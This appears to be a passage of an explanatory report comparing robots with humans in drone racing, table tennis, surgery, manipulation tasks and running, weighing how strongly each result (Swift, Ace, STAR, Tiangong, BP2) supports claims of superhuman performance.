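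The race times are stronger evidence. Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time. Swift lost ten races, eight because it hit a gate or its opponent and only two because it was slower. It had no information about the other drone, so it took the same risks whether ahead or behind, while human pilots with a clear lead could slow down to avoid a crash.

The drones had the same weight, shape and motors, but Swift reacted faster. It took 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, against an average of 220 for expert pilots. At 22 metres a second, roughly the drones' top speed, a drone travels 0.9 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.8 metres in 220. Swift also left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier on average, which could account for about a quarter of its half-second lead. It could measure the drone's acceleration, which a pilot sitting beside the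 course can't feel. The pilots had faster cameras, which took 120 pictures a second to Swift's 30.

The pilots had a week to practise on the course, and Swift's developers had a week of recorded flights, a map and motion capture. But a change in lighting could make Swift fail, and it wasn't trained to continue after a crash, while the pilots could continue if their drone still flew.

### Abu Dhabi, 2025 and 2026

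The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League ruled out much of this preparation for a competition in April 2025. The organisers supplied the drones, designed the course and banned motion capture at every stage. Teams could not measure the course precisely. Each autonomous drone had motion sensors and one forward-facing camera, whereas Swift had used a stereo camera, which helps to judge distance.

The winning team came from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands. Its drone used the gates, whose openings were all 1.5 metres wide, to find its position. A neural network marked the pixels that belonged to a gate, a second program located the corners, and the drone calculated its position from the gate's size and shape in the image.

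Two hardware problems interfered with this method. In tight turns, the accelerometers reached their limit of 16 times gravity and gave false readings, which caused several crashes. The team then had its program detect these moments by comparing the readings with a model of the drone, and use the model's predictions instead. Crashes also tilted the camera by a degree or two on its flexible mount. After a repair, the team flew a cautious lap and calculated the camera's new angle from the difference between where the gates appeared in the images and where they should have appeared.

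TU Delft's control network set the speed of each motor directly. Swift's network output a desired rotation, which an ordinary feedback controller converted into motor speeds. Such a controller becomes unpredictable near the drone's limits, because a motor at full power can't provide any more thrust. TU Delft's network had trained on a simulation of the motors, so it could learn manoeuvres they could carry out. It had only three layers of 64 artificial neurons and issued new commands 500 times a second. During training, the team varied most of the simulated drone's properties by 40 per cent or more.

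The team trained several versions, which traded speed for reliability. The most reliable took about 23 seconds for two laps and completed 88 per cent of its 43 flights. The fastest took 16.56 seconds, and the team used it in the last rounds against human pilots.

TU Delft's drone raced three champion pilots in a knockout tournament and, by the team's account, beat them all. The organisers' list gives the drone's times in the first two heats as 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, but gives no times for its opponents in those heats or for either side in the final. A team member told the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025), whose researchers had developed the drone's type of network for spacecraft, that the drone crossed the finish line first in the final. The list doesn't confirm this or show how the organisers decided the final.

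The best time recorded for any of these pilots in a heat is 19.71 seconds, 19 per cent longer than the drone's best. That difference is probably more informative than the results of three short heats, though a pilot trying to win a heat has no reason to fly at the limit once the other drone is out of the race. Reaction time at the start did not affect the difference, because the clock started at the first gate. The drone flew autonomously, but its engineers adjusted the network between runs, as they told ESA.

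In January 2026, human pilot Minchan Kim of South Korea beat an autonomous drone from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi by five heats to four. TII's drone had flown the fastest autonomous lap of the event, 12.032 seconds, according to DroneLife's *A2RL Drone Championship Tests Autonomous Racing Performance* (2026). *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that Kim often let the drone take an early lead and flew cleanly behind it until it crashed. In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover.

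| | Swift, 2022 | Abu Dhabi, April 2025 | Abu Dhabi, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera on the autonomous drone | Stereo | Single | Single |
| Motion capture | For training only | Banned | Banned |
| Format | 25 races against three pilots | One heat against each of three pilots | Best of nine against one pilot |
| Result for the autonomous drone | Won 15, lost 10 | Three wins claimed, no time for the final | Won 4, lost 5 |

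The contest showed that autonomous drones still had Swift's problem with crashes, but a 5–4 score, the closest possible in a best-of-nine contest, doesn't show that humans had regained a lead. A TII researcher told Dajani that unfamiliar lighting could disrupt the camera and that turbulence from a nearby drone could make theirs lose control. Kim complained of the same turbulence, but he could adjust to it. TU Delft's drone couldn't detect other aircraft either. In a four-drone race in 2025, it flew so much faster than the others that it caught up with one and crashed into it from behind.

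The league also races full-sized cars, which were further from human level. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that in 2024 the autonomous cars were at best 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat, though lap times improved greatly in the second season. The cost of crashes may explain why the cars were further behind, since a team can afford to crash a one-kilogram drone many times while learning how fast it can fly, but not a full-sized car. A lack of sensors is an unlikely explanation, because each car carried seven cameras, three laser scanners and four radars.

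### Ace: a body for table tennis

A table tennis player has to respond to every shot, whereas a drone racer can mostly ignore its opponent. The ball can travel at over 20 metres a second, spin more than 150 times a second and reach the other player in under a quarter of a second. Earlier table tennis robots used standard industrial arms, which were too slow for professional play. Sony's research division, Sony AI, spent about five years building a robot called Ace specifically for the game.

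Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) derived the design of the table tennis robot Ace from recordings of skilled players (*Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*). Two of Ace's eight joints slide the arm along rails beside the table, and the other six rotate. A competitive shot requires at least eight joints, because the robot has to control the racket's position (three numbers), the direction its face points (two), and the speed and direction of its stroke (three).

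Ace's arm can repeat a full stroke every 0.8 seconds, and the centre of its racket reaches 22 metres a second. Mukai and colleagues had aimed for 20 metres a second, the racket speed of elite players in a smash. Top players in a match rally averaged about one shot a second. Ace's arm is therefore about as fast as a very good human arm, while a machine that solves Rubik's cubes is many times faster.

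A lighter arm accelerates faster, so a computer program removed material from the four main structural parts wherever it added little stiffness, cutting their combined weight from 15.5 to 10.6 kilograms. An analysis of earlier matches had also shown one shoulder motor working within 6 per cent of its maximum torque. Replacing it with the next larger motor raised that margin to 54 per cent.

Even with these motors, the racket lags behind its commands by up to 6 milliseconds. At full speed, this delay leaves it 12.8 centimetres behind the commanded position, nearly twice the distance from the racket's centre to its edge, so Ace would miss the ball if it ignored the delay. Mukai and colleagues measured the delay of every joint and built it into the simulator, and the controller learned to issue its commands early. Their model predicts the racket's position to within about half a millimetre on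 average.

### How Ace measures spin

Nine ordinary cameras around the court photograph the ball 200 times a second, and a computer calculates its position from the different angles. Spin is harder to measure. A ball spinning at 9,000 revolutions a minute turns 150 times a second, so it makes three-quarters of a turn between pictures. That looks the same as a quarter-turn in the opposite direction. The ball also covers only a few pixels in a wide view, and its printed logo blurs.

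Hu, Schilling and colleagues (2026), in *Event-based Gaze Control System for Accurate Real-time Spin Estimation*, solved this with three event cameras. In an event camera, each pixel sends its own signal almost immediately when the light falling on it changes, so the camera doesn't take whole pictures. A telephoto lens gives a close view of the 4-centimetre ball, but the view is only 1.8 degrees wide, or about 9 centimetres at a distance of 3 metres. Turning a whole camera fast enough to follow the ball would be impractical, so the camera stays still and is pointed at two small mirrors that can change direction in 0.4 milliseconds. A liquid lens keeps the ball in focus.

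Because the mirrors follow the ball's flight, most of the remaining changes in the image come from its rotation. The program works out the spin as follows:

1. It guesses a speed and an axis of rotation.
2. It turns each reported change back by the angle the ball would have rotated since a chosen moment.
3. It checks how sharp the combined image is. With the right guess, changes caused by the same edge of the logo land in the same place, and with a wrong guess they smear.
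4. It adjusts the guess until the image is as sharp as possible.

Doing this thoroughly takes too long for a match. Hu and colleagues ran the slow version on recorded shots and used the results to train a neural network. The network makes a fast first estimate, which a shorter search then refines. It also estimates its own uncertainty, so if the logo faces away from one camera, the system uses the camera with the least uncertain result. The system produces 750 estimates a second with a delay of 3 milliseconds. On average, they differ from the slow version's estimates by 8.8 per cent in speed and 6.4 degrees in axis.

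Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) gives the robot's total delay from sensing to movement as 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for an elite player. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels about 40 centimetres during Ace's delay and 4.6 metres during the player's, which is more than the 2.74-metre length of the table. A human therefore has to start moving before seeing where a fast ball is going, and relies on the opponent's stance and swing. Ace can wait for the ball, which is probably its largest advantage and comes partly from equipment around the court that no human player has.

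### Training and serves

Ace learned to rally entirely in simulation, starting from shots that human players had hit in recorded games. Its controller received the same imperfect measurements it would have on a real court. A second network, called a critic, ran only during training and estimated how well each situation was likely to turn out. The critic received the simulator's exact figures for the ball, which made its estimates more accurate and so improved the controller's training.

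The simulator had to calculate the ball's flight, its bounce on the table and its contact with the racket. Sony's researchers used equations for each, with neural networks to correct the equations' errors. Some errors appeared only against stronger opponents. For example, the simulated air slowed very fast shots too much, so smashes that landed on the table in simulation flew too far in reality. Data from each set of matches therefore improved the simulator, which produced a better player that could draw harder shots from the next opponents.

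For its 2026 matches, Ace used one network with nine skills, one for each combination of three aiming directions and three types of spin. Another program varied the skill from shot to shot, which made Ace harder to predict. Sony also added a reward for moving early to a good hitting position, because professionals left less time between shots. Ace still tended to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, which its developers disliked because it could limit the variety of its shots.

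Serves allow more planning because the opponent doesn't affect the ball until after the stroke. Ace's first serves came from a genetic algorithm, which varies the best serves found so far and keeps the improvements. According to Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026), the team later used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of what makes a serve difficult and tries candidates that are promising but unlike those it has already tested. Many early serves failed on the real robot because they depended on one exact toss. The new search tested each serve with many tosses, so more serves worked on the robot.

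### Ace's matches

In April 2025 Ace played five elite players, who had each competed for more than ten years and trained about 20 hours a week, and two professionals. It won three of the five matches against the elite players, and seven of the 13 games in them. JST's *AI robot developed by "Sony AI" defeats table tennis players* (2026) reports that it lost both professional matches, to Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, and won one of the seven games. According to Sony AI (2026), Ace won 16 points directly from its serves against the elite players, who won eight between them from theirs.

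In December 2025, Sony AI's table tennis robot beat two more elite players and, for the first time, a professional, Mayuka Taira. It lost to another professional, who must have been Kazuhiro Yoshimura, because Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* lists only him and Taira as new professional opponents that month.

From February to April 2026, Ace played 24 best-of-three matches against eight current or former ranked professionals. In the table, "won" and "lost" refer to Ace, and Ace's score comes first in each game.

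| Date | Opponent (best world ranking) | Scores | Matches won–lost | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 Feb | Nagao (women's 195) | Won 11–4, 11–7; won 11–9, 11–8; won 11–5, 11–8 | 3–0 | No |
| 26 Feb | Shiomi (women's 32) | Won 11–6, 11–4; lost 11–9, 10–11, 7–11; won 11–7, 11–8; won 11–5, 9–11, 11–0 | 3–1 | No |
| 4 Mar | Ono (men's 296) | Lost 9–11, 7–11; lost 7–11, 5–11; lost 6–11, 5–11 | 0–3 | No |
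| 18 Mar | Shiomi again | Won 11–10, 11–7; won 11–3, 11–3 | 2–0 | No |
| 18 Mar | Okano (men's 179) | Won 11–5, 11–5; won 11–0, 11–3 | 2–0 | No |
| 25 Mar | Kihara (women's 13) | Won 11–1, 11–3; won 11–6, 11–2; won 11–6, 6–11, 11–5 | 3–0 | Yes |
| 25 Mar | Ryuzaki (men's 99) | Won 11–3, 11–2; lost 9–11, 7–11; lost 11–5, 7–11, 9–11 | 1–2 | Yes |
| 25 Mar | Igarashi (men's 211) | Lost 11–8, 5–11, 10–11; won 11–10, 11–5 | 1–1 | Yes |
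| 21 Apr | Hirano (women's 5) | Won 11–6, 11–3; won 11–3, 11–7 | 2–0 | Yes |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches and beat every opponent except Daito Ono at least once. The first five sessions were internal assessments without external umpires. Ace won 10 of 14 matches without umpires and 7 of 10 with them, so there is no sign that the lack of umpires favoured the robot.

Mukai and colleagues write that Ace met nine professionals in the spring of 2026 and defeated eight, but the published scores support seven out of eight. They may have counted Maki Shiomi twice, because the table has nine sessions and Ace won at least one match in eight of them. The ninth opponent could also be Seiya Kishikawa, a professional whom they thank but who appears in none of Sony's published results.

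Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women but 4 of 10 against men. After losing to it, Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals, estimated that Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. She thought men with more power or better serves could break through its defence. Her estimate for women fits the results, as Ace also won all three of its matches against Miyuu Kihara, then ranked 26th. Her estimate for men looks too high, as Ono beat Ace three times without losing a game and was ranked 357th a month later.

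Ace may have improved after that defeat. Shiomi won one match and two close games against it in February but lost more heavily on 18 March. Sony had been adding shots from such sessions to the training data. The results include no rematch with Ono to confirm the improvement.

Spin remains a weakness for Ace. In April 2025 it returned over 75 per cent of balls spinning at up to 450 radians (about 72 turns) a second, but the heaviest spin in the sport is about twice that. By 2026 it hit the ball about as fast as the professionals but still could not match their heaviest spin.

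### How far the matches followed the rules

Sony AI states that all the matches complied with official competition rules, but for safety, players couldn't reach into the robot's side of the court, and the two sides didn't change ends. Ace serves with one arm, launching the ball from a small cup beside the racket. An automatic feeder fills the cup. The international rules let an umpire allow one-handed serves for players with a physical disability, and Mukai and colleagues applied that exception to the robot.

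Four games in 2026 ended 11–10, although the international rules require a two-point lead. This scoring favoured neither side and may come from Japan's professional league, whose rules the 2025 matches followed, according to Nature Asia's *ロボット工学:卓球ロボットが鮮やかなプレーを披露*.

Match length may matter more. Ace's losses to Ando and Sone in April 2025 were in best-of-five matches, judging by the number of games, but its 2026 matches were best of three. All eight professionals were also new to Ace in 2026. A player needs time to find an opponent's weaknesses, and Ace has no emotions or body language to read. Tonin Ryuzaki lost his first match to it 3–11, 2–11 and then won the next two, while Fumiya Igarashi did the reverse. These sessions don't establish a pattern, but a longer series against the same opponents would be a harder test. Ace's developers say that its training has concentrated on hitting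 the ball and that its tactics and match strategy could improve.

Mukai and colleagues suggest that the present hardware could beat the top-ranked man with more match data and training, though they add that top players' ability to adapt might prevent it. The hardware part of this claim is plausible because the racket is fast enough, but the rest is a forecast. The peer-reviewed paper in *Nature* covers only the April 2025 matches, in which Ace lost to both professionals, and the later results come from Sony itself.

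### Surgery and hand tasks

Living tissue, like a human opponent, moves in ways that are hard to predict. In 2022 researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that their Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) had joined two ends of intestine in four live pigs by keyhole surgery. An operator chose among plans that the software proposed, and STAR placed the stitches. On artificial tissue, its stitches were more consistent and accurate than those of expert surgeons, whether the surgeons worked by hand or steered a surgical robot.

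Even spacing matters in this operation because a gap between stitches can leak, but it is only one measure of how well one step is done. A surgeon also has to reach the intestine, deal with bleeding and decide whether to operate at all, and STAR did none of these.

In 2025 a group from the same university reported on a system called SRT-H, which performs one stage of gallbladder removal. The stage is a sequence of 17 tasks in which the robot identifies two tubes, closes them with clips and cuts them. SRT-H learned by imitating recorded human demonstrations. One neural network uses the camera images to generate the next step in words, and another turns the words and images into movements, much like the vision-language-action models that control some general-purpose robots. SRT-H completed the sequence without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders in its test, though more slowly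 than a surgeon.

The organs had been removed from the animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes are also too few to establish that a procedure is safe, because a system that failed 31 per cent of the time would have a 5 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

Robot arms trained with RL-100, a method that Chinese researchers published in 2025, succeeded in all 900 test attempts across seven tasks, including bowling, folding cloth, unscrewing, and pushing a T-shaped block into a marked position. Under this method, a robot first imitates human demonstrations, then improves by reinforcement learning on recorded attempts, and finally practises on the real hardware.

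The human comparison is less impressive than that number. The researchers report that their robots were about as fast as, or faster than, people steering the same kind of robot by remote control. A person pushing a block through a robot arm can't feel it and has to work with the arm's delays, and pushing it by hand would be much easier. Matching a remote operator in bowling and block-pushing therefore shows that the program uses the arm well, but not that the robot bowls or handles objects better than a person.

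The 900 successes are evidence of reliability. If every attempt carried the same risk, such a run would be unlikely at a failure rate above about 0.33 per cent. At that rate, a factory arm that repeats a job 2,880 times in a shift could still fail nine times. The result also applies only to the tasks and surroundings in the test.

### Why these tasks suited robots

The drones and Ace shared three advantages, one of which was fast feedback. Swift and Ace responded five to eleven times as quickly as their opponents, and in both sports a fifth of a second can decide the outcome. The same lead in reaction time would help little with folding laundry, because the cloth stays still while a person thinks.

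Another was a simulator close enough to reality for a controller to practise in. Flight is unusually easy to simulate because a few equations describe how a drone or a ball moves through air, and researchers can measure and correct their errors. A racing drone should touch nothing, and Ace's racket touches the ball for only about a thousandth of a second. But a robot that sews intestine stays in contact with soft material that stretches and folds, which nobody can model as accurately. This helps explain why SRT-H learned from human demonstrations and RL-100 from practice on real hardware, both of which produce experience far more slowly than simulation.

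The third was a clear score that researchers could turn into a reward. A computer can calculate a racing drone's progress towards the next gate as a single number at every moment, and a drone that raises this number will fly a faster lap. Returning a table tennis ball to a chosen part of the table is almost as easy to score. A reward for surgery would have to weigh speed against tissue damage and the risk of a leak several days later.

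These advantages also limit each controller to its task. TU Delft's drone works out its position from the corners of square gates, and Bahnam and colleagues note that it would need a new network for gates of other shapes, whereas human pilots adapt to them without any training. Ace depends on twelve cameras calibrated to one court. Its skill at table tennis does not enable it to pick the ball up off the floor, though its sensors, motors and training methods could be useful in other machines, as Sony hopes.

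## 2024 to 2026: running robots, human records and animals

Unlike a racing drone, a running robot has to hit the ground thousands of times without breaking or falling over. In April 2024, a group of engineers and biologists concluded that animals were still much better at this than robots. By August 2026, robots had beaten the human records for the half-marathon and the 100 metres. These results overturn part of the 2024 conclusion, though humans are slow runners for their size.

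### Good parts, poor runners

*Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024) compares running animals and robots on range, agility and robustness. Range is how far a runner gets on its own. Agility covers speed, jumping and turning, and robustness is how well a runner keeps its range and agility when its body or the ground changes. Animals were ahead on all three, so Burden and colleagues asked whether animals simply have better parts.

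| Subsystem | Where animals lead | Where engineering leads |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Fat delivers about 50 times as much energy per kilogram as a battery | Batteries deliver energy faster, and a fuel tank fills faster than an animal can digest |
| Frame | Bone has a fine structure that resists cracks | Carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff for its weight and about 10 times as strong |
| Actuation | Muscle gives 2 to 5 times the torque per kilogram of a motor without gears | Motors give at least 10 times the power per kilogram and can be over 90% efficient, against about 30% for muscle |
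| Sensing | A human has about 250,000 touch and stretch receptors | Strain gauges detect much smaller deformations |
| Control | Brains have far more neurons and connections | Signals travel at least 1,000 times faster through a network cable than through a nerve |

Muscle's lead in torque disappears once a motor has gears. With a gear ratio of 10, the joint turns a tenth as fast as the motor but with ten times the torque. However, gears also make the motor's rotor harder to turn from the joint's side by the square of the ratio, or 100 times in this case. A highly geared leg therefore yields little when the foot hits the ground, unless engineers put a spring between the gears and the leg.

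*Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (Sunbeam, 2025) proposes calling a robot's joint "human-level" only if it matches human torque and power at the same angle and speed, and can keep doing so without overheating. It argues that a high peak torque isn't enough to meet that standard.

Burden and colleagues then imagined a runner built from the best parts of both kinds, with fat for fuel, carbon-fibre bones, muscles and fast electronic nerves. They suspected that even in a simulation where nothing breaks and the controller has perfect information, such a runner would not approach an animal's agility or robustness. By elimination, they blamed poor integration, meaning that engineers don't know how to combine good parts into a good runner. They named four obstacles:

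- Engineers lack good measures of agility and robustness.
- Improving one part can make another worse.
- Parts behave differently together than they do alone.
- There are far too many combinations to try them all.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a thought experiment. Ranking animals above robots was also partly a matter of judgement. Burden, in *Why can animals outrun robots?*, writes that the existing measures were inadequate and that the group didn't want to embarrass colleagues by scoring their robots. He also concedes that a part does explain the gap in one case. Fat greatly helps a runner that must cover the greatest distance without refuelling, but that advantage disappears if the runner can recharge on the way.

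Burden and colleagues still expected legged robots to outrun animals someday. Animals have had 1,000 to 10 million times as many generations as robots, yet robots have improved much faster.

### The Beijing half-marathons

Before 2025, humanoid robots ran slowly and not for long. *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* gives Atlas a top speed of 2.5 metres a second and about an hour of running on one battery, while a healthy young adult can jog at about 3 metres a second for a long time.

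The first half-marathon for humanoid robots took place in Beijing in April 2025, on a separate track beside a race for 12,000 people. According to VICE's *Robots Competed Against Humans in the First Humanoid Half-Marathon*, 21 robots started and six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, an average of 2.2 metres a second. It followed a human pacer, fell once and needed three battery changes.

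Most of the robots had handlers running beside them. El Español's *Cabezas perdidas, caídas y sobrecalentamientos* (2025) describes handlers who held the robots on leashes, steered some by remote control and sprayed them with liquid to cool the motors. Most of the hardware did not hold up over the distance. Alan Fern, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told WIRED that the distance mainly tested the hardware's durability.

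A year later, Lightning, a robot from the Chinese phone maker Honor, won the Beijing half-marathon in 50 minutes 26 seconds (Associated Press, *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record*, 2026). It navigated the course autonomously. Another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds under remote control, but the scoring rules gave Lightning the title. Only about 40 per cent of the robots in the race were autonomous.

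The remotely controlled robot took 4 per cent less time than the autonomous winner. If the two machines were otherwise alike, autonomous navigation slowed the winner only slightly on this course. Some other robots had more difficulty navigating. One fell at the start line and another ran into a barrier.

The human record on the day of the race was 57 minutes 20 seconds, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set six weeks earlier (World Athletics, *Kiplimo breaks world half marathon record with 57:20 on Lisbon return*, 2026). In August, Yomif Kejelcha of Ethiopia ran 56 minutes 51 seconds in Buenos Aires, a time that became official in November (Serrano, *Kejelcha recupera el récord mundial de medio maratón oficial*, 2026). His run cut the autonomous robot's lead over the human record from 6 minutes 54 seconds to 6 minutes 25 seconds.

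### The World Humanoid Robot Games

The second World Humanoid Robot Games took place from 22 to 26 August 2026 at Beijing's speed skating oval. Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that 2,056 robots from 16 countries took part, and that robots beat the men's world records in the 100, 400 and 1,500 metres and the high jump. These results are not official records, because the robots competed under their own categories and conditions.

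A new version of Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres for large robots. It ran 9.39 seconds early in the Games, 8.86 in a semi-final and 8.64 in the final, 0.94 seconds faster than Usain Bolt's record. Popa (2026) reports in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* that a robot from the same developer cleared 2.88 metres in the high jump. In 2025 the winning robot in the 400 metres took 88 seconds, about twice the human record.

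| Event | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 autonomous, 48:19 remotely controlled | 57:20 in April 2026, 56:51 from August |
| 100 metres | No figure | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 88 s | Faster than the human record | About 43 s |
| High jump | No figure | 2.88 m | 2.45 m |

The robots beat the human records at the time by similar margins. They were 14 per cent faster in the half-marathon, 11 per cent faster in the 100 metres, and 18 per cent higher in the high jump.

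### How the robot beat Bolt's time

A runner's speed is step length multiplied by step rate. Bolt took 41 steps in his record run, so his steps averaged 2.44 metres and he made about 4.3 a second. According to AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026), Tiangong took more than 50 steps in its 9.39-second run, which included almost a second standing still after the start signal. Its steps therefore averaged under 2 metres, and it made about 6 a second once it was moving.

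Short, quick steps reduce the load on each leg. While a runner is moving at a steady height, the upward force from the ground must equal the runner's weight on average. The foot is on the ground for only part of each step, so the force during contact has to be larger:

force during contact ÷ weight = time per step ÷ contact time

If a runner moves at 12 metres a second and travels 1 metre while a foot is down, each contact lasts 0.083 seconds. During contact, the leg has to push with an average force of 2.8 times the runner's weight at 4.3 steps a second, but only twice the weight at 6 steps a second. Taking more steps per second also lets a robot correct its balance more often, because it can do so at each landing.

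Swinging the legs back and forth faster is difficult with muscles. A muscle can only pull, so a second muscle has to bring the leg back, and each pulls more weakly the faster it shortens. A motor can turn a joint either way and has far more power for its weight than a muscle. Park Suhan, a South Korean roboticist, told Reuters that Tiangong's gait seemed to reflect what its motors do best rather than an attempt to copy human sprinters. Tiangong's developer had also made the torso and waist lighter and improved the motors, the joints' range of movement and the control software.

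Longer legs are another way to gain speed. Honor lengthened its robot's legs from 95 to 105 centimetres before the Games, and one of its robots ran the 100 metres in 9.32 seconds in trials. If a leg swings through the same angle at the same rate, making it 10.5 per cent longer makes the robot 10.5 per cent faster. But a longer leg is also harder to swing. For a weight at the foot, resistance to turning grows with the square of the distance from the hip, so the same change increases that resistance by 22 per cent.

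Tiangong won despite a poor start. Iain Hunter, who works with the US athletics team, estimated that Bolt would have reached the 5-metre mark almost two seconds before the robot. If that estimate is for the 9.39-second run, the robot gained about 2.2 seconds on Bolt over the remaining 95 metres.

Posture explains much of the slow start. A runner who pushes hard against the ground while standing upright tips over backwards, so the body has to lean forward until its weight balances the push. The tangent of the lean angle, measured from vertical, equals the runner's acceleration divided by gravitational acceleration. A trained sprinter averages 4.8 metres per second squared over the first 5 metres, which requires a lean of about 26 degrees. Human sprinters start from a crouch with their feet against blocks, whereas Tiangong started upright without blocks.

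Even world-class sprinters slow down in the last 20 metres as their muscles tire, but Tiangong held its speed to the finish, then crashed into a padded wall. A runner slowing from 12 metres a second at 4 metres per second squared needs 18 metres to stop and has to plant each foot well ahead of the body. A sprint doesn't reward stopping well, so a team that only wants to win has little reason to work on it.

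### More speed from similar motors

The humanoid records alone can't show whether Burden and colleagues were right about integration, because Tiangong's developers improved its motors and its design at the same time. A four-legged robot called BP2 is a better test. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that BP2 reached a top speed of 10.74 metres a second outdoors. The previous fastest electric four-legged robot, HOUND, had reached 6.5. The motors of BP2's hardest-working hind leg peaked at 1,765 watts and HOUND's at about 1,706, so BP2 was 65 per cent faster with hardly any more power.

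BP2's designers reconsidered the common assumption that a robot's legs should be as light as possible. Cheetahs and greyhounds have heavy legs. Tao and colleagues started from Christiaan Huygens's 1665 observation that two pendulum clocks on the same beam synchronized. The swinging pendulums push the beam back and forth, and its movement affects them both.

Imagine motors driving two such pendulums through small swings in step. Each has mass m, and the beam has mass M and can slide sideways. From the equations that Tao and colleagues give, the torque needed to accelerate each pendulum, as a share of what it would need on a fixed beam, is:

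M ÷ (M + 2m)

If the beam weighs as much as one pendulum, the share is one third. The beam slides the opposite way to the pendulums, so their weights travel a shorter distance through space for the same angle of swing. Heavier pendulums move the beam more and increase the saving.

A running robot's body acts like a beam and its legs like pendulums hanging from it, though the legs don't all swing in step. At 10 metres a second, according to the model, reversing the swing of one thigh takes about 250 newton-metres of torque, 2.5 times what the hip motor can produce. The movement of the body and the other joints supplies the rest. Tao and colleagues used a computer to search for the running motion and the leg design together, so that this extra torque came when it was required.

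This is good evidence that better integration can add speed without stronger motors. But BP2 also had springs in its legs and cleated feet based on cheetah paws and sprinting shoes, so the cause isn't isolated. The model covers only straight-line running, and heavy legs that help with that might make turning harder.

BP2 ran 100 metres in 12.2 seconds, against 11.2 for a professional sprinter and 16.1 for untrained adults in the same tests. The professional's time was well short of world class. Over the first 5 metres, BP2 accelerated at 2.38 metres per second squared, less than the untrained adults. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, also from 2026, reports a faster run by BP2, in 11.67 seconds. Tiangong averaged 11.6 metres a second in its 8.64-second run, which was faster than BP2's top outdoor speed in the tests by Tao and colleagues.

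### Heat and energy

Running heats a robot's motors, although it doesn't tire them. On a treadmill, BP2 stayed above 10 metres a second for 86 seconds while its hottest hip joint warmed by about 1.8 degrees Celsius every second, or 155 degrees in total. Heat weakens a motor's magnets, so the motor needs more current to produce the same torque. Heat also increases the resistance of the copper wires. If the wires warm by 155 degrees, their resistance rises by about 60 per cent and the same current produces 60 per cent more heat. Eventually BP2's motors could no longer provide the torque it needed to stay balanced.

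Under Sunbeam's proposed test, a speed is sustainable only if a joint warms by less than half a degree a second, so BP2 would fail at 10 metres a second. Even that rate would be far too high for a half-marathon, because the joint would warm by 1,500 degrees in 50 minutes. A long-distance robot has to lose heat as fast as it produces it. Overheating was a major problem in the 2025 race, and Honor's 2026 robots had a liquid-cooling system. The slower pace of a long race also helps, because it requires less torque.

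Engineers compare energy use by the cost of transport:

cost of transport = energy used ÷ (weight × distance)

A walking robot called Ranger covered 65 kilometres in 31 hours on a single charge. Burden and colleagues put its cost of transport, the energy used per unit of weight and distance, at half that of a walking human. It walked at about 2 kilometres an hour on a smooth track, where even a small rock could have tripped it. A robot can therefore walk efficiently, but Ranger's design gave up speed and robustness for that efficiency.

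Race results don't include the energy used, but a human runner's energy use allows a rough estimate of what a robot would need. A 60-kilogram person uses about 1,300 kilocalories in a half-marathon, the energy in some 140 grams of fat. A battery storing that much energy would weigh about 7 kilograms, because fat delivers 50 times as much energy per kilogram. Motors waste much less energy than muscles, so a robot that did only the mechanical work of a human runner would need a battery of a little over 2 kilograms. Tiangong's three battery changes in 2025 suggest that it needed much more, unless its batteries were very small.

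Batteries perform worse in the cold. On 8 November 2026, an 80-centimetre humanoid robot named Qestr entered an ultramarathon in Antarctica at about −24 °C. It wore a thermal jacket and was supposed to cover the marathon distance, but its battery ran out after about 3 kilometres, according to News.at's *Erster humanoider Roboter beim Antarktis-Ultramarathon* (2026), which lists Reuters among its sources. The human winner ran 100 miles in 17 hours 2 minutes, according to Men's Fitness' *A robot tried an Antarctic ultra. It lasted 3 km* (2026).

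The heat that muscles waste keeps a runner warm in such conditions, whereas a robot has to insulate or heat its battery. But Qestr is weak evidence about humanoids in general, since it was small, its maker is unknown and it made only one attempt. *China’s humanoid robot becomes first in the world to take 130,000 steps* (Ngo, 2026) describes a better result at −47.4 °C. A Unitree G1 robot in a padded jacket walked autonomously over snow and ice in north-west China and traced the Winter Olympics emblem. Even at 20 centimetres a step, 130,000 steps would be 26 kilometres, though its operators may have changed the battery along the way. If this account from Chinese state television is accurate, extreme cold need not stop a well-prepared humanoid.

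### Which animals the robots have outrun

Burden and colleagues wrote in 2024 that animals were faster than robots "at all scales", even on regular ground. Robots have now disproved this for one species. The comparison with other mammals is less flattering. Tao and colleagues use a formula that earlier researchers fitted to the top speeds of mammals from mice to elephants:

top speed = 25.5 × mass^0.26 × (1 − e^(−22 × mass^−0.6))

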